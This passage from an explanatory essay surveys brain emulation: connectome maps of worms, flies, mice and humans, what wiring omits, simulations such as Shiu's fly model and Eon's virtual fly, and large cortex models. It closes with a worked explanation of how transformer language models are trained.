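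The table gives the main maps since then. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues detected about 130 million synapses in the female fly and assigned 54.5 million of them to pairs of identified neurons. The table uses the assigned number for both adult flies, but counts all the synapses the software detected for the samples of mouse and human cortex.

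| Nervous system | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | About 10,000 | All |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 | About 500,000 | All |
| Adult female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | All, without the nerve cord |
| Adult male fruit fly | 2026 | About 166,700 | 125 million | All, with the nerve cord |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | More than 200,000 cells, including cells that are not neurons | About 500 million | About 1/500 |
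| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million | About a millionth |

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project funded by the US government, and the human one is the cubic millimetre that Shapson-Coe's team mapped. Both are much less complete than the fly maps, because people have corrected only a small share of the neurons and many axons run out of the block. Some axons are too long for any sample of this size. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* reports on neurons in the mouse brainstem whose branching axons have an average total length of 35 centimetres. Many of these axons reach the cortex, so a cubic millimetre of cortex would contain pieces of them but not their cell bodies.

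A second map of a female fly came out in 2026 and includes the nerve cord. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), it covers 155,916 neurons, and 155 proofreaders spent about 38.6 person-years correcting it. Only 18 per cent of its synapses have identified cells on both sides, so it is less complete than the male fly's map.

With several flies mapped, researchers can check how well one fly's brain represents another's. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that their fly's strong connections and number of cells of each type largely matched an earlier map of half a fly's brain. The exception was the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells. Its main neurons vary a lot between flies, and some of its wiring is close to random, so copying a particular fly's brain would require a map of that fly's own mushroom body. Accidents of development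 also cause differences within a single brain. Berg and colleagues found that one type of visual neuron was missing from one side of their fly's brain.

### Faster methods and the mouse

A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. At the fly team's pace, proofreading a map of it would take about 18,000 person-years. Rubin hopes a mouse will need a team of only 50 people, as the fly did. At that pace, 50 people would need about 370 years, so to finish in ten they would have to proofread each neuron 37 times faster. Mouse neurons are also larger, so there are more places where the software can make mistakes.

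Better software can save some of this work. Januszewski and Jain report that adding computer-generated neurons to the training data for PATHFINDER, Google's newest tracing system, made it faster and more accurate. Labelling also takes less work with each map of the same species, though the first mouse map will have no earlier one to draw on. For the 2026 female map, researchers used programs to match its neurons with those in earlier maps and gave 147,846 of them an existing label, often after a person had reviewed the match.

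Expansion microscopy could replace the electron microscope with a much cheaper light microscope. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli, Johann Danzl and colleagues in Austria, working with Google, published a version called LICONN. They swelled brain tissue to about 16 times its length in every direction, enough for software to trace the wiring. The largest piece they traced was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

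PRISM, a method from the California research organisation E11 Bio, combines expansion microscopy with protein labels that differ from neuron to neuron. In 2025 the group reported that these labels made automatic tracing eight times as accurate in a sample of mouse hippocampus measuring about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. Both methods look promising, but a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the larger of the two samples.

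Nobody has started to map a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health announced $150 million for 11 projects to develop the tools. One, led from Harvard with Google's help, aims to map about ten cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, roughly 2 per cent of the mouse brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still listed a map of part of the mouse brain as future work. The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished map. Researchers have already imaged its whole brain and are working on a fully proofread map.

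### What is missing from a wiring map

A connectome shows which neurons touch and how many times. Researchers often use the number of contacts between two neurons to estimate how strongly one affects the other, but the estimate is rough. The count doesn't show whether a synapse weakens or strengthens when several signals arrive in quick succession.

It can be unclear even whether a connection excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, give the example of the worm neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate but excites it because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. Some neurons in the mammalian retina release both a transmitter that usually excites and one that usually inhibits.

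Some neurons also pass electric current to each other directly, through channels called gap junctions. The worm's map includes these, but the available fly maps show only chemical synapses, according to the encyclopedia article *Drosophila connectome*.

Two neurons with the same connections may also behave differently because of their own chemistry. Berg and colleagues mention a type of fly neuron that fires spontaneously at different rates in males and females, although they found no difference in its wiring.

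Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The brainstem neurons with the very long axons release one of them, norepinephrine, which helps regulate attention and learning. According to SciTechDaily, one group of these neurons became active when mice changed their choices after a bad result, and another group fired faster just before the mice ignored cues that might have led to a reward. A connectome could show where these neurons' axons go, but not how much norepinephrine they were releasing at a given moment or how the cells around them would respond to it.

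### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how much all this matters in *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers know best. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, used a focused beam to stimulate one neuron for up to half a second, and watched the other neurons in its head. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

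Researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons without one, so the wiring matters. But in a large fraction of directly connected pairs, the second neuron reliably failed to respond.

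A signal can also reach a neuron indirectly, so comparing the results with direct connections alone would be unfair. The researchers instead simulated the whole network. They took the strengths of the connections from the wiring, estimated from gene activity whether each one excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the simulation's predictions scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

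They then let a program choose the best strength and sign for every connection, without adding any new ones. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that measuring every wired synapse perfectly would not have been enough.

Signals that travel outside synapses account for part of the gap. Neurons can release peptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons do not touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so a model can't treat them all as slow background changes. *TWISP* (2024), which describes the engineered worms, reports a case where stimulating AIY strongly activated two neurons called AIM, although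 AIY has no known direct synapses with them.

The experiment has weaknesses as a test of the wiring. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones even before they were held still. Responses also varied between trials, and the researchers required strong evidence before they counted a pair as either connected or unconnected. Some of the simulation's errors may come from its simple assumptions about how neurons behave. Still, the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did, which would be surprising if those responses were mostly noise.

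### Marder's crabs and lobsters

Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has spent decades studying a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can remove the circuit and keep it alive in a dish, where it still produces regular rhythms. A fast rhythm, which repeats about once a second, drives the muscles that filter food, and a slower one moves the teeth inside the stomach.

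When Marder and others added different neuromodulators to the dish, the rhythms sped up or slowed down, and neurons fired at different points in the cycle. Some neurons left one rhythm and joined the other. When the researchers washed the chemical out, the old pattern came back, so the neurons can't have rewired themselves. Someone with a perfect map of the circuit therefore couldn't predict its rhythm without knowing which chemicals were present.

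The same rhythm can also come from different settings. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified form of the circuit. They kept its wiring diagram fixed but varied synapse strengths and cell properties. Hundreds of thousands of versions closely matched the real rhythm, and some of these had very different settings from one another. A model with the wrong settings might therefore look right until a neuromodulator or a change of temperature disturbed it.

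These results count against the idea that wiring alone determines behaviour, but they do not rule out emulation. A neuromodulator's effects depend on which receptors each cell has and what those receptors do, and researchers can measure both.

### Can the missing information be inferred?

Measuring every cell in a large brain would be infeasible, so supporters of emulation hope to measure each type of cell instead. Neurons of the same type use many of the same genes, so they should have similar receptors and channels. The male fly has about 14 neurons per type on average. In 2023 Zizhen Yao and colleagues used gene activity to divide the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 groups, which would put more than 13,000 neurons in the average group. Measuring by type could therefore save much more work in a mouse than in a fly, if cells in the same group behave alike.

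The transmitter labels in the fly maps are good evidence for this approach. Experts usually cannot tell from an electron microscope image which transmitter a fly synapse uses, but Nils Eckstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that an image classifier identified the right one for 94 per cent of neurons. The images evidently contain more chemical information than people had noticed. The neuron that fires differently in male and female flies is a counterexample, since its type and wiring are the same in both sexes.

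There is also direct evidence that the size of a synapse indicates its strength. In 2021 Simone Holler, Gregor Schuhknecht and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. The strength of the synapses rose in proportion to their size. They studied only a few connections between one kind of neuron, so the relationship may be different elsewhere in the brain.

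Peptide signals are harder to infer because they don't show up in the wiring, but gene activity can help. In 2023 Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues combined data on which worm neurons make which peptides with tests of which receptors respond to them, to map the peptide signals that could pass between all 302 neurons. Experiments like Randi's are still necessary to find out which of these signals occur.

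The most impressive result is a model of the fly's visual system, described in *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. The model's builders fixed its connections according to the map and adjusted the unknown values until it could detect motion. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in about 25 independent studies, none of which the builders had used to adjust it. Here the wiring and a known task were enough to recover a lot of missing information. Vision suits this method unusually well because the circuit repeats the same pattern many times and researchers know what it is for.

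The rules of learning are harder to infer from a wiring map. The size of a synapse may indicate how strong it has become, but not what made it change or what would change it again. Researchers can find such rules by stimulating living neurons and measuring the result. A circuit in the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish learns to predict the sensory signals produced by the fish's own electric pulses. Curtis Bell and colleagues showed in 1997 that synapses there weaken or strengthen depending on which of the two connected neurons fires first. In September 2026 a team led from Columbia University published a wiring map of part of this hindbrain. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped make the map, say that combining it with other data produced the most complete model so far of how a vertebrate brain learns.

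## What happens when a mapped brain is simulated?

A connectome is a static map, so researchers simulating a brain have to add rules for how each neuron responds to signals. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) did this for the fruit fly in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They took 127,400 neurons from an early version of the female fly's map, gave them all the same simple rule, and checked the results against living flies.

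### A leaky neuron

The rule is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Like Good's simplified neuron, a leaky neuron adds up its input and fires at a threshold, but the effect of old input also fades:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the voltage inside the neuron, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons, which pushes the voltage up or down. Without input, the voltage leaks back to rest over about 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, 1.8 milliseconds later g changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. It rises if the upstream neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, and v returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

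When one spike reaches a resting neuron through 100 excitatory synapses, the input g jumps by 27.5 millivolts. It fades so quickly that v rises by only 4.3 millivolts, peaking after about 9 milliseconds. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses. If the upstream neuron fires 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough, because more spikes arrive before the voltage has leaked away.

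Little of this comes from measurements of the neurons in the map:

| Part of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Mapped in one fly, with some software errors |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted by a program from images of its synapses |
| Resting voltage, threshold and timing | Earlier fly experiments and models; the same for every neuron |
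| Effect of one synapse (0.275 millivolts) | Chosen to make the feeding circuit work |
| Activity without input | Assumed to be zero |
| Neuromodulators, peptides, gap junctions, the shapes of neurons | Left out |

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues simulated this by making the sugar-sensing neurons at the tip of the proboscis fire at random moments, at average rates from 10 to 200 times a second. The signal passed through neurons in the fly's feeding region to a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. At the lowest rate, 45 neurons in the whole brain responded, and at the highest, 455 did.

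Shiu and colleagues had set the effect of a synapse so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum, so the fact that MN9 fired is not a successful prediction. But this was the only number they had to adjust, and it could not determine which neurons would carry the signal. MN9 fired in every simulation that used the real map, but in only 1 of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. They do not seem to have readjusted the synapse's effect for each shuffled brain, which would have made the comparison fairer.

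Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9.

### How many predictions held?

Shiu and colleagues ran a broader test using flies in which light activates one type of neuron at a time. They found 106 of these types in the map and simulated activating each one. The model predicted that 11 would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those made real flies lift the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also made real flies lift the proboscis.

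The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model's predictions of movement are more impressive. It was right about 10 of the 11 types it picked, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that produced movement.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were correct. Without the 106 types, the figure drops to 84 per cent, which is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy on harder questions.

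Researchers had suspected that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding, though not strongly enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The model also did well on a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, even though researchers had not used that circuit to set the effect of a synapse in the model. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same neuron in this circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses, and the model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it.

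The model's failures are just as useful. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not simulated ones. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits part of the feeding circuit, so it probably works by lifting that inhibition. In the model no neuron is active without input, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene that cells need to make peptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so Usnea probably signals with a peptide, and the model doesn't include peptides.

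Changing the effect of a synapse by 30 per cent in either direction lowered the accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent. But when Shiu and colleagues assumed that the transmitter glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms among the 106 types rose from 1 to 16 per cent. At least in these circuits, knowing whether a neuron excites or inhibits seems more important than knowing exactly how strongly.

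These results are good evidence that wiring determines much of what happens in short, fast circuits between a sense and a muscle, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the brain. The model also cannot simulate learning or hunger, and Shiu and colleagues did not expect its firing rates to be accurate.

### Eon's virtual fly

Shiu now leads engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains. In March 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon claims to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder quoted by Futurism, described brain emulation as copying a brain "neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse" and running it.

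Three days after the first announcement, Eon Systems published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The simulated fly's brain is essentially the 2024 model. Its body is NeuroMechFly, a simulation with 87 joints that other researchers had already built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and from a few of the brain's output neurons back to the body.

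| What the fly does | What the connectome contributes | What engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans its antennae | The path from touch neurons to the neurons that trigger cleaning | The virtual dust, and the leg movements |
| Eats | The path from sugar neurons to MN9 | The movement of the proboscis |
| Turns | The activity of two types of output neuron | How sharply a given activity turns the fly, and the steps |
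| Walks forward | The activity of one type of output neuron | How fast a given activity moves the fly, and the steps |
| Sees | The wiring of a separate model of the visual system | The link from that model to the brain; it barely affects behaviour yet |

A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon uses only a few of them. In a real fly, the nerve cord turns these signals into steps. The map Eon used does not include the cord, so Eon replaces it with trained controllers that imitate the walking of real flies. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body.

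Simulating the nerve cord might make the trained controllers unnecessary. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a simulated connectome to find a circuit that could produce the rhythm of walking. The male fly's map includes both the brain and the cord, so nobody would have to combine maps from different animals.

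Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at Janelia, thinks any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model is more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

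Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington similarly showed that a simulated animal's realistic walk is not evidence that its brain is realistic. In *The digital sphinx*, the group connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained artificial neural nets linking the two with reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results. The simulated fly walked convincingly, even though a worm has fewer neurons in total than a real fly uses to control its legs.

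Reviewers of the paper agreed with the warning but found the experiment incomplete. Brunton's group suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well but did not test one. Worms also crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have helped with walking.

The sphinx is a stronger objection to the walking of Eon's fly than to its feeding and cleaning. Trained controllers would probably keep the fly walking with almost any brain that sent a steady forward signal. But in the 2024 model, the connection from sugar to MN9 nearly always failed when the wiring was shuffled, and later training isn't needed to explain why it works with the real wiring. Eon could settle much of the dispute by shuffling only the connectome and reporting which behaviours remain.

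By mid-October 2026 Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly, according to Троицкий вариант. The newspaper also could not find the source of the 95 per cent figure in Eon's announcements. The figure matches the model's score on the 106 cell types, but that score comes from a test of one movement, not of a whole fly.

Hobbyists have since connected fly connectomes to video games. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a version of the male fly's map that leaves out the weakest connections and fits into a file of about 23 megabytes. A map is easy to copy once someone has made it, but these projects are not evidence that the simulated brains work like real ones.

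### Why is there still no complete worm?

The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their wiring since 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. It has produced models of the worm's muscles, body and neurons, but not a simulated worm that behaves like a real one. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected a detailed model of 136 worm neurons to a simulated body. They adjusted the connections until pairs of neurons were active together about as often as in real recordings. The simulated worm crawled towards food in a zigzag, which is a good imitation of one behaviour. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* described worm models in general as largely unsatisfying.

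Part of the reason is that the wiring leaves out a lot, including the chemical signals outside synapses whose effects Randi and colleagues measured. Most worm neurons also don't fire spikes but pass on signals that vary smoothly with their voltage, so a simple rule in which a neuron fires at a threshold doesn't describe them. Researchers would need to know how each cell turns input into output, and the cells are so small that they are hard to record from with electrodes. Measuring one cell of each type would save little work, because the 302 neurons belong to 118 types. In an animal with so few neurons, a mistake about one of them may also matter more than it would in a large group of similar cells.

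The fly and worm tests were too different to show which animal is easier to simulate. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or whether a particular movement would occur, in two circuits that researchers already understood well. Randi and colleagues compared the responses of thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. Nobody has tested the fly model that way, and it might do badly.

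### Fitting the missing values

Researchers can use a program to find the values that a map leaves out, instead of assuming them. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for the model of fly vision that learned to detect motion. The model has tens of thousands of neurons but needs only 734 adjustable numbers, because the neurons fall into 64 types and those of the same type share their properties.

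Researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values, and the versions that did the task best also tended to respond most like real neurons. The model's agreement with earlier recordings is strong evidence for the mapped wiring and for the assumption that this circuit evolved to detect motion. To use this method, researchers must be able to specify the task a circuit performs, and that would be difficult for most of the human cortex.

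Training a connectome to do a task does not always reveal how the animal does it. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the wiring of the fly's brain as the fixed structure of a network that learns to control a simulated body. This wiring may well be a good starting point for a controller, but if training can freely adjust how signals travel along the connections, the finished network can make the body walk in a way that no fly does.

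A team led from Stanford went further by predicting neurons' responses without a wiring map. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes the team's artificial neural net, which predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. The researchers trained it on about 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. According to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, it also predicted the responses of tens of thousands of neurons to kinds of images it had not been trained on, as well as the neurons' types and locations.

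The network probably gives the best prediction of activity in any large piece of mammalian cortex, but it is a simulation in Zanichelli's sense, not an emulation. Experimenters can use it to search for the image that most excites a neuron, but not to test the effect of cutting a synapse, because its internal units do not correspond to the mouse's neurons and synapses.

### Bigger simulations

Other projects have aimed to simulate larger brains. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he predicted that researchers could build an artificial human brain within ten years. By 2015 his team had simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The simulated neurons had branches and several kinds of ion channel, so they were far more detailed than leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. But the team had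 no connectome of that tissue, so they placed typical neurons in a virtual block and used rules to decide where their branches would form synapses.

Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose for funding in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, computing tools and many scientific papers, but did not simulate a human brain.

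One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure and a lesson for anyone who expects that adding detail will be enough. That judgement is fair if the project's aim was the one Markram announced in 2009, but Blue Brain was more successful at collecting data about neurons and building software. Its main mistake was arguably to add detail to each neuron without knowing how the neurons in any one brain connect.

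Computers have since made much larger models possible. In 2025 GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported on a simulation of the mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, which ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, called it a technical milestone that shows much larger models are achievable. That is a reasonable claim about computing, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team had to generate most of the model's individual connections from averages and rules.

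The same is true of a larger project at Jülich in Germany. In late 2025 Markus Diesmann's group and its partners reported that their software could scale to a network roughly the size of the human cortex, with about 20 billion simple spiking neurons and 100 trillion connections, on the JUPITER supercomputer. If the group ran its program again with different random numbers, it would get a network with the same statistics but almost entirely different connections. At most one of the two networks could match a particular person's wiring, and there is no reason to think either would.

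Models of individual people's brains also exist, but they are very coarse. The Brighter Side News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 brain regions, so one region stands for nearly a billion neurons. A model adjusted to one person matched that person's brain scans 12 per cent better, on average, than a model of the person's group. The adjusted values also correlated with the amount of grey matter in each region, which the researchers had not used for fitting. But the average correlation was only 0.27, so each measure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. That accuracy may be enough to study dementia across thousands of people, but it is not enough to copy any one person's brain.

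### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to build a much better model from brain scans. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the researchers want to train an artificial neural net on about 14,000 hours of recordings, collected over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

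The recordings will come from two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine will track blood flow in areas about a millimetre across. The other scanner will measure the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, which shows changes within milliseconds but locates them less precisely. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The team plans to test the model on other groups' data and on conditions absent from its training, and to compare it with simpler models. It will also release its data and models to other researchers.

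The institute's boldest hypothesis is that a model that matches both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in more detail than either scanner can. It hopes the result will rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. This hypothesis seems the most doubtful part.

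Combining the scans could show more about where and when activity occurs than either does alone. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons. If two neighbouring neurons of the same type swapped activity, the blood flow and the magnetic field would hardly change, so the scans cannot show which of them was active, and training on more hours of scans would not help. Behaviour might narrow down the possibilities a little, but Marder's simulations of the crab circuit suggest that very different settings can produce the same output. The model might learn what typical activity looks like at a finer scale, especially if the team adds recordings from patients with electrodes. That would be valuable for medicine but would not produce a copy of any particular person's brain.

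### What would count as an emulation?

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a simulation counts as an emulation. Eon says it is drafting a framework for measuring how faithful an emulation is. Троицкий вариант reports that Brunton's group proposes calling a model an emulation only if its parts keep their biological meaning. This criterion rules out the sphinx, but it does not specify how accurate the parts have to be.

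A reasonable test would begin with predictions about situations that the builders did not use to adjust the model. It would then include interventions, such as silencing the same neuron in the animal and in the model, which should change both in the same way. A model that only imitates the animal's behaviour will usually fail this part of the test, because its internal causes are different. A model with the real wiring should also do better than one with shuffled wiring and the same amount of training. Since animals learn, the model should also change with experience as the animal does.

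No model can be perfect, because even the same animal responds differently from one trial to the next. A fair standard for a generic emulation is that its errors be no larger than the differences between two animals of the same species. A copy of an individual would need smaller errors.

The worm is the best animal for this kind of test because researchers can already stimulate most of the neurons in its head one by one, and a laboratory can grow thousands of genetically identical worms. No model has passed such a test so far, and the table lists what each would still have to do.

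| Model | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Shiu's fly brain | Correct activity throughout the brain, including in hungry flies and after learning |
| Eon's virtual fly | The same, with a simulated nerve cord producing the steps and worse results when the wiring is shuffled |
| Worm models | The right response to stimulating each neuron, in normal worms and in mutants without peptide signals |
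| Lappalainen's visual system | The right changes when experimenters silence cell types; even then it would emulate only part of the brain |
| The Stanford network of mouse visual cortex | Internal parts that match neurons and synapses, and the right response when experimenters disable some of them |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | Wiring from one real piece of tissue, and activity that matches recordings from it |
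| The mouse cortex on Fugaku | The wiring of a real mouse, and that mouse's responses and learned behaviour |
| Human-scale networks on JUPITER | The wiring of a human brain, and the ability to perceive, speak and learn |
| Models of 90 brain regions | Individual neurons and synapses, and the person's memories and skills |
| Stanford's digital brain | Correct predictions for single neurons in people it was not trained on, the effects of stimulating them, and a match between its parts and the brain's |

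## How do deep-learning systems differ from brains and from Good's machine?

Large language models are artificial neural nets that engineers train to predict text. Nobody copied them from a brain, but they can hold a conversation, which no simulated brain can do. They have some of the features that Good wanted in his machine, but they learn in a way he did not describe. Researchers disagree about how much they have in common with brains.

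### From text to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. At first "fare" has the same vector in "bus fare" as in "how did you fare". The network's layers then change the vectors step by step until the last token's vector contains enough information to predict the next token.

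Nearly all these models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017. The central operation in a transformer is attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes three further vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value. It then compares the token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score, s = q·k / √d. The product q·k multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries. An exponential formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

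share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

In the words "The passenger missed the ferry because it", the query for "it" might score 3 with "ferry", 1 with "passenger" and 0 with "missed". If we ignore the other words, these scores become shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model mixes the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the vector for "it", which now carries information about the ferry. The model connects "it" with "ferry" because training set the weights that produce the queries and keys, not because anyone programmed that connection.

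After attention, each vector passes separately through a small net of artificial units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, as units did in Good's day, and then applies a nonlinear function to it. Stanford's *Course Notes* explain that without this function a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. They also discourage thinking of the units as neurons and the connections as synapses.

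Attention and the small net together make up one layer. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and 405 billion weights. It is a useful example because Meta documented it thoroughly, while several leading companies keep such figures secret. Llama's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole net again.

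### How training sets the weights

The weights start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, the model reads existing text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "the ferry fare is five pounds" and the model gave "pounds" a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. If it gave 0.5, the error would be 0.69.

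Backpropagation then calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, and training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Llama was trained this way on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Predicting text well requires more than grammar. To continue "the ferry leaves at nine and takes two hours, so it arrives at", a model needs some equivalent of addition.

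In later stages engineers train the model on good example answers and then use reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version in 2025. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program marks the answers. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. The training program makes every token in the right answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores.

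Marking a whole answer right or wrong gives useful and useless steps the same credit. The mark also carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, whereas text prediction supplies a correction at every token. This is one reason models learn language mostly by prediction and are trained with rewards afterwards.

### One weight, three rules

A small example shows how this differs from the learning that Good and Hebb had in mind. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 through a weight of 0.5, and its other inputs contribute 0.3. Its output is 0.8, but it should have been 0.2. The error, defined as half the squared difference, is 0.18.

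Suppose a connection carries an input of 1 to a unit that outputs 0.8 when the right output is 0.2. Under Good's rule, the connection's weight has a few fixed levels, say 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Because the connection has just helped to activate the unit, its weight has a small chance, say 1 in 100, of moving up one level. A simple Hebbian rule strengthens a connection in proportion to the activity at both ends, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A gradient step changes the weight in proportion to the input and the error in the output. Here the output is too high, so with the same learning rate, the weight falls by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.06.

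| Rule | New weight | New output | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's chance steps | 0.50 (99 times in 100) or 0.75 | 0.80 or 1.05 | 0.18 or 0.36 |
| Hebbian | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
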